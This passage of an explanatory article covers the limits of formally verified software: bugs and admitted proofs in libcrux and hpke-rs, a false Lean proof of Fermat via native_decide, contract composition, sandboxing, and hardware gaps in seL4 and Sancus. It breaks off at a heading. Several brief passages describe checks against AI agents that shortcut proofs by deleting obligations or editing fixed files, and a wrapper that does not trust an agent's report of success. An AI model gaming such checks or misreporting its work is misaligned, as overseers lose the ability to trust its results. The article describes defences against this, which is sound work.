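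Two of the other bugs were safety checks that could never fail. HPKE encrypts each message with a nonce, a number that must not repeat under the same key, because a repeat can let an attacker read or forge messages. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reports that hpke-rs kept a 32-bit message counter and compared it with the standard's limit of 2^96 − 1, which no 32-bit number can reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to 0 and the nonces began to repeat. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the bug 9.3 out of 10 for severity. That rating reflects the damage more than how often it would happen, because a program sending 1,000 messages a second would need about 50 days to repeat a nonce, and the library's functions for sending a single message were never at risk.

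The other useless check was in ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard for digital signatures. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a verification program must reject a signature if certain numbers in it reach 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) points out that libcrux had doubled one term of this limit, raising it to 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check always passed. An honest signer never produces a signature with numbers that large, but a malicious one could have made signatures that libcrux accepted and other libraries rejected.

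### A specification that gives 312 instead of 208

The first of the four errors in specifications and proofs affected no users. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses each number to d bits, and the recipient expands the result x back to roughly the original value. The standard defines this expansion as 3329 × x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Integer division drops the remainder, so programmers round to the nearest number by adding half the divisor first. Here the divisor is 2^d, and half of it is 2^(d−1). The F* specification in libcrux added 1,664 instead. That is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3,329, and the author seems to have copied it from the compression function just above. For d = 4 and x = 1, the two formulas give:

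| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specification in libcrux | (3329 + 1664) / 16 = 312.06 | 312 |
| Published standard | (3329 + 8) / 16 = 208.56 | 208 |

The Rust code used the correct constant and returned 208. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* states that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input, for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10 but exaggerated for d = 11, where the wrong constant adds only about 0.31 before rounding, so the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. The specification is still wrong, and anyone could have caught the error by running the specification on the standard's test data.

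The second error was in the specification of encryption. To multiply polynomials quickly, ML-KEM converts them to another representation, called the NTT form, and then converts the product back. The specification left out one conversion back, so it added a polynomial in NTT form to two ordinary ones, which gives a meaningless result. The Rust code did the conversion, and the English comment above it described the right formula, but the function's formal postcondition repeated the specification's mistake.

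### Proofs that the build skipped

If code is correct but its specification is wrong, a proof that the two match should fail. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a proof that failed because the fault was in the code instead. The code produced output from SHA-3, which stores its data in blocks of 8 bytes. Suppose a program requests 5 bytes and then 19 more. The second request should return the 3 bytes left in the first block, followed by 16 bytes from the next two. The code wrote the 3 bytes, then wrote the 16 over them from the start of the output, and left the last 3 positions unfilled. A test that requested all the output at once would have passed. The proof could not be completed for requests that start in the middle of a block, and the AI agent working on it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix.

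In libcrux, the module that connects the ML-KEM code to its specification was on a list called `ADMIT_MODULES`. F* accepts the proofs of every module on that list without checking them, so it never reported a failure. Meanwhile, the project's status file listed "yes" for this module's correctness.

A default setting hid the third error. One function in libcrux unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095. A lemma, which is a small theorem used in a larger proof, stated that each of these numbers fits in one bit and is therefore 0 or 1. Its author had probably copied it from the function that unpacks 1-bit numbers. F* would have needed a long time to check this module, so it was on a second list, of slow modules. The build file contained these lines:

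```
VERIFY_SLOW_MODULES ?= no
ifeq (${VERIFY_SLOW_MODULES},no)
    ADMIT_MODULES += ${SLOW_MODULES}
```

Unless someone changed the setting to "yes", the build also admitted the slow modules. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that changed it. The status file listed the module as fully verified, but according to a comment at the top of the source file, it had received only a "lax" check, which skips the proofs. The developer who wrote the false lemma had meant to improve on an explicitly admitted proof by replacing it. The change removed the visible warning, but the default build still admitted the result.

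The fourth error was in the specification of multiplication for AVX2, a set of vector instructions on Intel-type processors. The function takes two numbers, x and y, but returns x times x. The same file contains axioms (statements that F* accepts without proof) that describe ordinary multiplication. For 3 times 0, the definition gives 9, while an axiom gives 0. A prover that has both facts can use the contradiction to derive any statement, true or false.

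The file hides the function's definition from the solver, which uses only these axioms. Proofs built on them may therefore well concern the right operation, though they would lose their value if a developer later made the definition visible. Symbolic Software's conclusion that F* would accept incorrect code in any such proof seems too strong. The error was only in the proof files, and the processor multiplied correctly.

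### Cryspen's account

On 12 February 2026, a week after the first findings, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, published a statement saying that Cryspen has not verified all of libcrux and that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. Users also have to trust F*, the Rust compiler, the system libraries and hax, the tool that translates Rust into F* for verification. Cryspen tests the library on only a few common platforms. Bhargavan stresses that libcrux is young and in pre-release, as its version numbers below 0.1 indicate, and asks people to talk to the developers before relying on it. Bhargavan also says that Cryspen has begun to rewrite its documentation to make the limits clearer.

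Bhargavan acknowledges two of the bugs. One was in replacement code for an instruction that some Arm processors lack. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), this code passed the wrong arguments and corrupted SHA-3 hashes, which led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan had written the replacement code and tested on newer Arm machines, which never ran it. The other bug was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. Bhargavan adds that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

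Whether that last claim still holds after the later findings depends on what counts as verified code. In one sense it does, because none of the four errors made the running program wrong. But the status file listed the decompression function's proof as complete when F* had never checked it, so it would be more accurate to call that code correct but unverified.

The statement also says that Cryspen runs verification automatically, because a change to verified code can invalidate its proof. According to Bhargavan, all the code must be reverified before any proposed change is merged. This appears to conflict with Symbolic Software's finding that no automated job checked the slow modules. Both accounts could be true if the job ran F* on every file but accepted the slow modules without checking them. The developers would then have seen successful runs even if the skipped proofs no longer held.

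Cryspen has since fixed many of the bugs. Its *Security Policy* promises an advisory for every release that contains bug fixes, starting in February 2026. The advisory of 12 February, which GCVE reproduces, credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the problems, and OSV's *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026) lists the repair to the message counter a day later. On 4 March, Cryspen merged fixes for the signature check and another error in the ML-DSA verifier, again crediting Kobeissi. It does not appear to have replied publicly to the findings about specifications.

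The pre-release label was a fair warning to anyone who read it, but it is harder to reconcile with the article about Signal, which says the ML-KEM code offers "a high degree of assurance" and describes its use in a messaging app with millions of users.

Tests by outsiders suggest that libcrux's ML-KEM code itself is good. bshastry compared libcrux with mlkem-native and Google's BoringSSL on 77.7 million generated inputs and found no disagreement about correct results, although the tests reached only about 60% of the relevant lines in libcrux. Kobeissi's own firm, Symbolic Software (2026), reports that libcrux passed all 54 tests that could run on it, while four of the other libraries failed at least two each. These results are evidence of how the code behaves, but they don't establish what anyone had proved about it.

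### Five types of failure

Kobeissi sorts the bugs into five types. The table follows Red Sky Alliance's descriptions and adds an example of each from the two libraries.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Code for a particular processor differs from the model in the proof | The Arm replacement code corrupts SHA-3 hashes |
| Code that calls a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error | A wrapper crashes the program when decryption correctly reports a bad message |
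| The specification omits a rule that some users need | The library accepts two signatures where some systems allow only one |
| Code that assembles verified parts contains a mistake | The ML-DSA verifier checks the previous count instead of the current one |
| The specification or proof is wrong | Decompression gives 312 instead of 208 |

The third type is the most debatable. In ECDSA, an older signature standard, anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one without the private key. Bitcoin forbids one of the two forms because the change can alter a transaction's identifier. But Bitcoin uses a different curve from the one in libcrux, and the ECDSA standard permits both forms. A library that accepts both therefore follows the standard, and the problem arises only if an application expects signatures to be unique.

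Kobeissi compared these libraries with Amazon's AWS-LC, parts of which also carry proofs, and found the same types of gap in both, but the projects managed them differently. Amazon runs its proofs on every change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. It also states a narrower scope. Its proof repository covers "portions of AWS libcrypto", according to the description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *awslabs/aws-lc-verification*. In slides on the C code of its post-quantum libraries, Amazon Web Services (2026) lists 191 proofs for ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA and states that they cover memory safety and type safety, so readers can tell that these proofs don't establish correct results. Stating the scope clearly makes it easier to tell which parts still need ordinary review, though it doesn't make the code more correct.

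### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

Tools can provide the same information without relying on a project's own description. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Lean marked it as correct, although mathematicians had taken more than 350 years to prove the theorem.

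Lean can establish a fact by calculation in two ways. It can work through the logical definitions, with the kernel checking the result, or it can compile the calculation, run it and accept the answer as an axiom. The second method, `native_decide`, can be much faster, but it adds the compiler and all the compiled code to the trusted computing base.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used a function that extracts part of a string. When the researchers requested one byte at an enormously high position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. They proved one result by each method and concluded that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Fermat's theorem followed from that contradiction, as any false statement would.

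The kernel worked correctly, but the proof it accepted rested on a false axiom. A reader could find that axiom by running the command `#print axioms`, which listed four axioms behind the theorem. Three are standard in Lean. The fourth had `native_decide` in its name, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code. The problem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a related memory-safety fault about three hours after the report and the disagreement itself five days after it.

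### Checking a project from outside

The procedure below builds on an audit method from Kobeissi's paper that needs only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. A reader can follow most of the procedure without knowing how to write a proof.

1. Find the specification and compare it with the published standard. Constants, ranges and repeated steps deserve the most attention. Three of the four errors in libcrux look like copying mistakes, and in each case a correct version of a similar line was nearby. Check also where the test data came from, because expected answers that the code itself produced cannot reveal a mistake it already contained.

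2. List the axioms and admitted proofs. In Lean, `#print axioms` does this for a given theorem. In an F* project, a text search is a good start:

   ```
   grep -rnE "admit|assume|lax|SLOW_MODULES" .
   ```

The search has to include the build files, because the module with the false lemma was admitted there, not in its own source. The search will still miss some axioms, because in F* a `val` declaration with no definition anywhere is also an axiom. The axioms about AVX2 multiplication had this form.

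3. Check that the proofs run on every change. Open the settings of the automated job and see whether it skips slow modules. A reader who can run the build can also insert a false statement and see whether it fails, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system with automatic checks against shortcuts, such as deleting a statement that needs proof or editing a file that is supposed to stay fixed.

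4. Match the proved modules to the code that runs on each platform. Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) reproduces the notes for version 0.0.3 of the ML-KEM package, which say that it contains portable code, AVX2 code for Intel-type processors and Neon code for Arm. The notes name the portable and AVX2 code as verified, but not the Neon code. Most phones have Arm processors, so a proof about the AVX2 code says nothing about the vector code they run. The match also has to reach the functions that users call. For ML-DSA, the build file listed 27 modules as verified, including arithmetic and encoding, but admitted the top-level code for signing and verification. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* is a better model, since it states that its proofs cover the portable code and not the vector versions.

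5. Read the stated assumptions, then look for the ones that nobody stated. The translator is an easy one to overlook. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, built five examples of Rust code that compiled, passed functional tests and went through hax without a warning, although each contained a security flaw. These were deliberate constructions, and they do not show that libcrux contains anything similar, but they do mean that a successful translation is not proof of a faithful one. Whole tasks can also fall outside the proof. Bertie, Cryspen's own implementation of TLS 1.3, has been the subject of formal verification research. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), Bertie's client checked that the server held the key in its certificate, but not who had issued the certificate or which website it was for. An attacker could have made a certificate for any site,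 and Bertie would have accepted it.

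## Can a guarantee hold when the surrounding code is unverified?

A component can pass every step of such an audit and still fail in use, because its proof applies only while its assumptions about the surrounding code are true. If that code also has a proof, engineers can check that it establishes those assumptions. Otherwise, they need a substitute for the missing proof.

Let A stand for what a component's contract assumes about the surroundings, and G for what the component guarantees as long as A is true. Suppose two components have the contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2), and E describes everything else in the system. The basic rule for joining them is:

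> If E and G2 imply A1, and E and G1 imply A2, then the combined system guarantees both G1 and G2 whenever E is true.

The combined system also has a contract. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) defines this contract so that its assumption can leave out whatever the components guarantee to each other. The combined system may therefore require less of its surroundings than its components do.

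### A hash map in two languages

In *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to a hash map, a data structure that finds values by their keys. They wrote part of it in C and part in Owlang, a small language modeled on Rust. The C code keeps an array of 10 buckets. To choose a bucket, it calls an Owlang function that divides the key by a number called the range and returns the remainder. With a range of 10, key 27 goes into bucket 7.

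| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function (Owlang) | The range is not 0 | The result is less than the range |
| Bucket lookup (C) | The result is less than 10 | The range it passes is 10 |

The contracts fit because the range of 10 prevents the function from dividing by zero, and a result below 10 keeps the lookup inside the array. Owlang's compiler rules out errors such as using memory after releasing it, but not division by zero or an index that is too large. Wu and colleagues proved separately that neither of these occurs, compiled both parts with verified compilers, and obtained one theorem about the safety of the linked assembly code.

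Suppose a programmer replaces the hash function with an unverified one that numbers the buckets from 1 to 10. Key 29 now goes into bucket 10, but the array's last index is 9, so the C code reads whatever lies just past the array and treats it as a pointer to a list. As with the copy routine, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. An unverified lookup could also crash the verified hash function by passing it a range of 0.

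### When each side relies on the other

The lookup passes 10 regardless of what the hash function does, which gives the reasoning a starting point. Without a starting point, the rule can lead to a false conclusion.

*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) describes two components that each assume their inputs are positive and guarantee that their outputs are positive. Suppose each one's output is the other's input. According to the rule, both outputs must be positive. But if each component instantly passes on whatever it receives, both outputs could be −1. Neither component has broken its contract, because the contract requires a positive output only when the input is positive.

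Induction over time can break the circle. Suppose each component's output depends only on inputs from earlier steps, and each must start with a positive output before it receives any input. Both outputs are then positive at step 1. These are the inputs for step 2, so the outputs at step 2 are positive too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

This argument works if the contract requires G to remain true for at least one step longer than A, because no component can then be the first to fail. *Conjoining Specifications*, by Abadi and Lamport, uses this form of contract. Requiring only that G is always true if A is always true is too weak. A component could output −5 at step 3, and if its input then turned negative at step 10, A would not always have been true, so the earlier mistake would not violate the contract.

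Induction works for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, but it does not work in the same way for liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Suppose each of two programs guarantees to send a message eventually if the other one does. If each waits for the other, neither ever sends anything and neither breaks its contract. Nothing goes wrong at any particular step, so induction has no first failure to rule out. *A Logical View of Composition* states that the circular rule is unsound in general but sound for safety properties under some additional conditions.

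### Testing the assumption at run time

The simplest replacement for a missing proof is a run-time check. The C lookup could compare each index with 10 and return an error if it is too large. This adds one comparison per call and would catch the misnumbered buckets.

Other assumptions are harder to test. To check that a list is sorted, a program has to read all of it. To check that a C pointer is valid, it needs a record of all the memory in use. Searching that record at every call would be slow. The search could also give the wrong answer, because an old pointer to released memory looks valid again once the program reuses that memory.

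A program can quickly test whether two buffers overlap if it knows their lengths. For example, a 32-byte buffer at address 1,000 ends at 1,031, so it overlaps one that starts at 1,020. But the unverified caller supplies the lengths, and the result can't be trusted if they are wrong. The test also takes much longer for larger structures. Comparing each of 100 buffers with every other takes 4,950 tests, and a program has to follow every pointer in two linked lists to compare them.

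*Combining Type Checking and Formal Verification for Lightweight OS Correctness* (Ijaz, Boos and Zhong, 2025) describes Theseus, an experimental operating system written in Rust. Theseus represents each region of memory as a Rust object that programs cannot copy, so each object has a single owner. However, Rust does not check whether two different objects describe overlapping regions, and this caused a bug in the original memory code. The new version creates the objects through a verified function, which searches the existing regions and refuses to create one that overlaps. Rust's type system then keeps each region exclusive, so Theseus tests for overlap only when it creates or changes a region. If a programmer later makes the objects copyable by mistake, the system no longer compiles.

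### A web server with a hostile handler

A component is robustly safe if its safety properties hold whatever code an attacker links with it. seL4's integrity theorem similarly holds whatever the other programs do, but it relies on the processor to keep programs apart. "Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F*" presents SCIO*, a framework that aims for this protection inside a single program.

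Its main example is a small web server that passes each request to an unverified handler. The researchers proved in F* that the server answers every request, assuming that a handler which reports success has sent a response. SCIO* turns this assumption into a test that runs when the handler returns. If a hostile handler reports success without sending anything, the test turns the report into an error and the server sends the visitor an error message. Another test runs when the handler tries to send a response, and rejects invalid HTTP or a second response to the same request.

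Tests like these come too late to stop some attacks. If a handler reads a password file and sends it over the network, checking its behavior afterwards does not undo the leak. SCIO* therefore makes the handler do all its input and output through a monitor, which checks each operation before it happens. In the example, the handler may open files only in one folder, may read and close only files it opened itself, and may write only by asking the server to send a response. The monitor keeps a list of the files the handler has opened, a list of the connections that have received data, and a note of whether the current request has been answered, so it does not have to store every past operation.

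The proof shows that the server combined with any handler in the model answers every request, but the model contains only programs that finish. A real handler could loop forever and leave the visitor waiting, so the theorem does not guarantee availability. It also does not cover a handler in C that can overwrite the server's memory, because handlers must be written in a restricted part of F* or a small language that translates into it.

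The theorem is weaker if the unverified code calls the verified component as a library. It then guarantees only that the unverified code follows the monitor's rules. Many verified components in real products, such as HACL* in Python, are libraries of this kind.

SCIO* lets the program continue after a failed test, because a server that crashed whenever a handler misbehaved would be of little use. But this also lets a hostile handler learn something about the server by observing which tests fail.

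### Sharing memory with a student's homework

SCIO* does not deal with memory that both verified and unverified code can change. *SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that does. Its first example is a program that grades homework. The student submits a function that should sort a linked list. The verified grader gives it a list, checks the result and records a grade. The function must be able to change the list but not the grade.

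Working out which memory the student's function can reach is hard, because the function can follow references from any object it receives to other objects, and can keep copies of those references for later. SecRef* therefore labels each new reference as private, and F* lets the grader pass on only references that the programmer has relabeled as shareable. A shareable reference can never become private again, and shareable memory can refer only to other shareable memory. The grade stays private, so F* can prove that calling the student's function does not change it.

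These labels exist only in the proof, so they add no work at run time. Facts about the shared list still need run-time tests. When the homework code returns, the program checks that the list is sorted, has no loops and contains the same values as before the call, which the program must record beforehand.

The method assumes that unverified code cannot invent a reference, which is true in a memory-safe language but not in C, where any number can serve as an address. Andrici and colleagues describe an earlier method for C by Agten and others, which hashes all the heap memory that a call should not change, once before the call and once after. If the two hashes differ, the unverified code has changed something it shouldn't have. A program with a gigabyte of such memory would have to read all of it twice per call.

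### Compiling without giving attackers new powers

SCIO* and SecRef* prove their theorems about programs in F*. A compiler has to translate those programs before they can run, and code in the target language may be able to do things that F* forbids. Suppose a verified program keeps a password in a private variable that no other F* code can read. If a compiler translates the program to C, any C function linked with it can read the password from memory. This can happen even if the compiler translates every instruction correctly, so a proof of ordinary compiler correctness does not rule it out.

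Secure compilation requires that linked code can do no more to the compiled program than code in the original language could do to the source program. SCIO* and SecRef* satisfy a very strong version of this requirement:

> For every attacker T in the target language, there is an attacker S in the source language such that every source program P behaves exactly the same when linked with S as its compiled version does when linked with T.

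If no source attacker can break some property of P, then T cannot break it either, because T achieves nothing that S could not.

Because the same S must work for every program, the theorem also protects secrets. Suppose two programs, P and Q, differ only in a secret key, and no source attacker can distinguish them. Compiled P with T behaves like P with S, which behaves like Q with S, which behaves like compiled Q with T, so T cannot distinguish the two keys either.

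SCIO* and SecRef* meet this standard for translation between two versions of F*, but the translation out of F* remains unproved. In 2026 Andrici and colleagues presented SEIO*, which meets the same standard when translating F* programs with input and output into a small separate language. An unverified program first builds a step-by-step description of how the F* program is put together. F* checks that the description matches the program, and a verified function then turns it into code. SEIO* does not yet support general recursive functions, and other tools must translate its output further before it can run.

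The example in the SEIO* paper is a verified wrapper around an unverified AI agent. The wrapper saves a file's contents, lets the agent work on the file, and then tests whether the new contents are a correct solution. It reports success only if they are. This makes the report of success reliable, but the wrapper does not restore the file after a failure or limit what the agent does to other files.

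### Confining the unverified code

Engineers can also leave the unverified code largely as it is and restrict what it can reach. Firefox has done this on all its main platforms since December 2021, using a tool called RLBox. Mozilla compiles several C and C++ libraries, including ones for fonts and spell checking, to WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code safely. It then compiles the WebAssembly to ordinary machine code. Each resulting library can read and write only its own block of memory.

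RLBox also marks everything that comes back from the library as tainted. The C++ compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value until a programmer adds a check or deliberately removes the mark. A sandbox makes it much easier to check that a pointer stays inside the library's block of memory, because the program can do so by comparing addresses.

The sandboxed code runs somewhat slower, and programmers have to write the checks by hand, with no proof that they are sufficient. An attacker who takes over the spelling library can still make it return wrong suggestions or never finish. RLBox confines only a few libraries and leaves most of the browser's code outside the sandboxes, so Firefox's verified cryptography still shares memory with unverified code.

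### Assumptions about the code underneath

A verified function also depends on the functions it calls. To prove anything about a function that calls unverified code, the developer has to write a specification of that code, which the verifier accepts without proof. Ijaz and colleagues report that verifying selected functions in Theseus increased the amount of code they had to trust, because they had to write specifications for parts of Rust's standard library, including functions that handle lists and compare values.

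The verifier needed only 32 lines of proof for 1,938 lines of code, but 309 of its 634 lines of specification describe code that was not verified. If one of these trusted specifications is wrong, the verifier may accept a false theorem, just as it might after an admitted proof.

Even when each part has a proof, there may be no theorem that combines the proofs. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes the verification of an Ethernet card driver on LionsOS, an operating system based on seL4. The team wrote the driver in Pancake, a simple language with a verified compiler. A team member with no previous verification experience did the work in about three months. The driver used about 10% more processor time than the C version, which made no noticeable difference to the overall system.

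| What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The driver meets its specification | An automatic verifier, Viper, accepts a translation of the driver |
| The translation has the same meaning as the driver | No proof yet |
| The machine code behaves like the Pancake code | Machine-checked proof, but only for the main entry point |
| The linker connects the driver to other code correctly | Trusted |
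| The network card and neighboring software follow their rules | Assumed |

The gap between Viper and Pancake matters because their arithmetic differs. Pancake's numbers wrap round to 0 when they become too large, while Viper's can grow without limit. The same kind of mismatch made (255 + 1) / 2 give different answers in F* and C. The translator makes Viper reject any calculation that could overflow, but a mistake in the translator could still make Viper accept a false claim about the driver.

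The compiler proof also has a gap. It covers programs that start at one main function, but LionsOS calls the driver through several functions. Zhao and colleagues expect the verified properties to carry over to the machine code, but acknowledge that no single theorem states this yet. They plan to verify the translator and extend the compiler proof. Wu and colleagues proved a single theorem for their hash map, but the hash map is a much smaller program and does not control a device.

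### What hostile surroundings cannot take away

Böhme describes a secure system as one in which attackers can't read or write what they shouldn't, or disturb the service for others. A component is easier to protect against unauthorized writing than against unauthorized reading or disruption of service.

| Property | Can it survive arbitrary linked code? | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else changes private data | Yes | The language, sandbox or kernel keeps other code out of that memory |
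| Unverified code performs no forbidden operation | Yes | Every operation goes through the monitor |
| Each accepted call returns a correct result | Yes | Run-time tests cover every precondition, and other code cannot corrupt the component |
| Secrets stay secret | Partly | Attackers learn nothing from timing or failed tests |
| Every request gets an answer | Usually not | The unverified code gives back control |

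The first three are safety properties, which a component can preserve by refusing to act. A server that rejects every request never corrupts a file, but it is useless. Availability also requires other code to work correctly. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, observe that no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough.

SecRef*'s other main example is a verified scheduler that shares a processor among unverified threads. F* proves that the scheduler gives them turns fairly, and no thread can alter the scheduler's records. But the scheduler can't interrupt a thread, so one that looped forever would stop all the others. The proof therefore covers only threads that finish their turns. A scheduler could use a hardware timer to interrupt a thread that runs too long. The other threads would then get their turns as long as the timer worked, but the interrupted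 thread might still never produce an answer.

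## What does a software proof say about hardware and the physical world?

A hardware timer can stop a runaway thread only if the timer works, and no proof about software can establish that. A proof about code relies on a mathematical model of the processor's registers, its memory and what each instruction does to them. A proof about a controller, such as the software that brakes a train, also needs a model of the machine under control (the "plant"), the sensors that measure it and the actuators that move it. Either model can differ from reality, and a proof checker cannot detect the difference because it works only with the models.

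### The processor in seL4's proofs

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, lists the assumptions behind their proofs. The table follows that list and adds an example of how each assumption could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | A mistake in the code that enters the kernel |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A cosmic ray changes a bit in memory |
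| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | An old translation survives after the kernel has withdrawn it |
| The start-up code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts in a state the proof does not cover |
| The developers found every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally | They missed one |
| No device writes directly to memory, or those that do behave well | A network card overwrites the kernel |
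| For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel that can leak information | Timing reveals a secret |

The network card is a practical problem because, like many devices, it uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets it read and write memory without going through the processor. Such devices can bypass the restrictions that the kernel sets for programs, so a driver that gives one the wrong address can break the kernel, which an ordinary driver cannot do. Engineers have to verify DMA drivers or use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which addresses a device can reach.

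The developers know that the last assumption is false, which is why the confidentiality theorem does not cover timing leaks.

### Instructions that never happened

Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, exploit the way fast processors work ahead. When a program reaches a branch whose direction is still undecided, the processor predicts the likelier path and starts executing it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores the registers. A model like seL4's does not include the execution of these discarded instructions.

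Discarded instructions leave traces on a real chip. They may have loaded data into a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and a program can tell whether something is in the cache by timing how long it takes to read. Spectre makes discarded instructions leave a trace that depends on a secret. Meltdown used processors that let such instructions work with the kernel's data before enforcing the rule against it.

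Neither attack changes any data, so seL4's proofs of functional correctness and integrity were unaffected. Rowhammer, a defect in some memory chips, can let a program change data that it has no permission to write, because repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in the next row. All the proofs assume that the hardware behaves as modeled, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption.

The seL4 researchers excluded fine-grained timing from their confidentiality theorem when they published it in 2013. Böhme nevertheless describes Spectre as a violation of seL4's confidentiality guarantee. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy*, a set of slides from the 2019 FMaS workshop, describes speculation as an "unknown unknown" until recently, but timing channels as a "known unknown" for decades. The exclusion was therefore deliberate, even though nobody had foreseen this way of exploiting timing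 channels.

### Removing the traces

seL4's developers added a defense against Meltdown on Intel-type processors as soon as the attack became public. They also wanted to block timing channels in general, without waiting for each new attack. *Time Protection* (2018), by Ge, Yarom and colleagues, proposed a way to do this and tested it in seL4.

Suppose one program holds a secret that must not reach another. The first can send a signal by filling part of a cache, which slows the second program's access to its own data. The kernel can prevent this in the large caches outside the processor core by giving each program memory that uses a different part of the cache. The small caches and prediction tables inside the core can't be divided this way, so the kernel has to reset them whenever it switches programs.

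The reset can itself leak information, because it may take longer if the first program has changed more data. If it takes between 3 and 9 microseconds, for example, the kernel could always wait until 10 have passed before starting the second program.

Existing chips did not fully support this. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the Intel-type and Arm processors Ge tested had no instruction to reset some of the state in the core, and some gave no way to turn off the feature that used it, so no kernel could close those channels. The seL4 researchers have since worked with ETH Zürich on a processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, with an instruction that resets everything in the core and waits until a set time.

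A reset instruction also makes a proof more practical. On older chips, software can clear a cache by filling it with other data. To prove that this works, the researchers would need an exact model of how the cache chooses what to replace, which a manufacturer may not want to disclose. With a reset instruction, they can rely on a simpler hardware guarantee that the reset removes every trace.

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that seL4's existing verification did not model time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), by Buckley, Sison and colleagues, formalized time protection so that it could be linked to the kernel's earlier proofs. The researchers planned to record every address that the kernel touches and prove that each belongs to the current program's share. But the record changes in more than 125 places, and many of the old proofs relied on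 nothing changing there. In *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026), Sison reported that this plan had caused too many breakages, and that more than 685 remained after the team had repaired others. The theorem is still unfinished eight years after the first proposal.

### A seven-cycle instruction

Small processors without caches are easier to model, and in a proof about one of them, researchers modeled every clock cycle. *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (2020) extends Sancus, a design that protects code and data in a memory region called an enclave, even if an attacker controls everything else on the device.

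An attacker can interrupt the enclave. The processor finishes its current instruction before responding, so the delay reveals how long that instruction took, and perhaps which branch the program chose. The designers added waiting time to make the delay constant. They then proved that being able to interrupt the enclave gives an attacker no extra information.

*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) found attacks that broke proved properties of both this design and VRASED, which lets a remote computer check what software a small device contains. Some attacks worked because the processor differed from the model, and others used abilities that the model did not give the attacker. A few problems were errors in the reasoning. The table lists the differences between model and processor that *Mind the Gap* found in Sancus, as summarized in *Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio,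 2024).

| In the model | In the processor |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One takes 7 |
| The first instruction after an interrupt takes its usual time | It takes one cycle longer |
| An interrupted enclave can resume only once | It can resume several times |
| Interrupt-handling code cannot restart the enclave | It can |
| There is one enclave | There can be several |
| Enclave code cannot use unprotected memory | It can |
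| Enclave code cannot change how interrupts work | It can |

An error of only one cycle caused the problem in the first row. The designers calculated the waiting time for instructions of up to 6 cycles, so a 7-cycle instruction made the delay visible again.

Bognar and colleagues supplied patches but warned that these fixed only the flaws they had found. They noted that at least three other designs build on VRASED and its security arguments, so the same flaws may affect those designs.

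Busi, Focardi and Luccio then used a tool, ALVIE, to look for mismatches automatically. ALVIE runs many short programs on a cycle-accurate simulation of the processor, builds a model of the processor's behavior from the results, and checks whether an attacker could distinguish two secret values. It found six of the seven earlier mismatches again. It missed the seventh, which involved several enclaves, because it could not yet create more than one. It also confirmed that the later patches for those six worked, and it found two new mismatches. In these, certain forbidden memory accesses or a request to reset restarted the whole processor, whereas the formal model handled both as exceptions. These results cover only the kinds of attacker and program that the researchers specified.

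Making the processor handle forbidden accesses as the model did would not have stopped it from leaking secrets, because the model was also wrong. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (Busi, Degano and colleagues) found that the model allowed an attacker to learn a secret by combining interrupts with exceptions. *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024) describes the original proof as pen-and-paper work, with about 35 pages of definitions.

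A proof assistant would probably have exposed this last error, because the theorem was false even in the model. It would not have found the 7-cycle instruction, because the model has no such instruction. VRASED had computer-checked proofs and still differed from its model, and finding that kind of error requires measuring the processor.

### When the rails are wet

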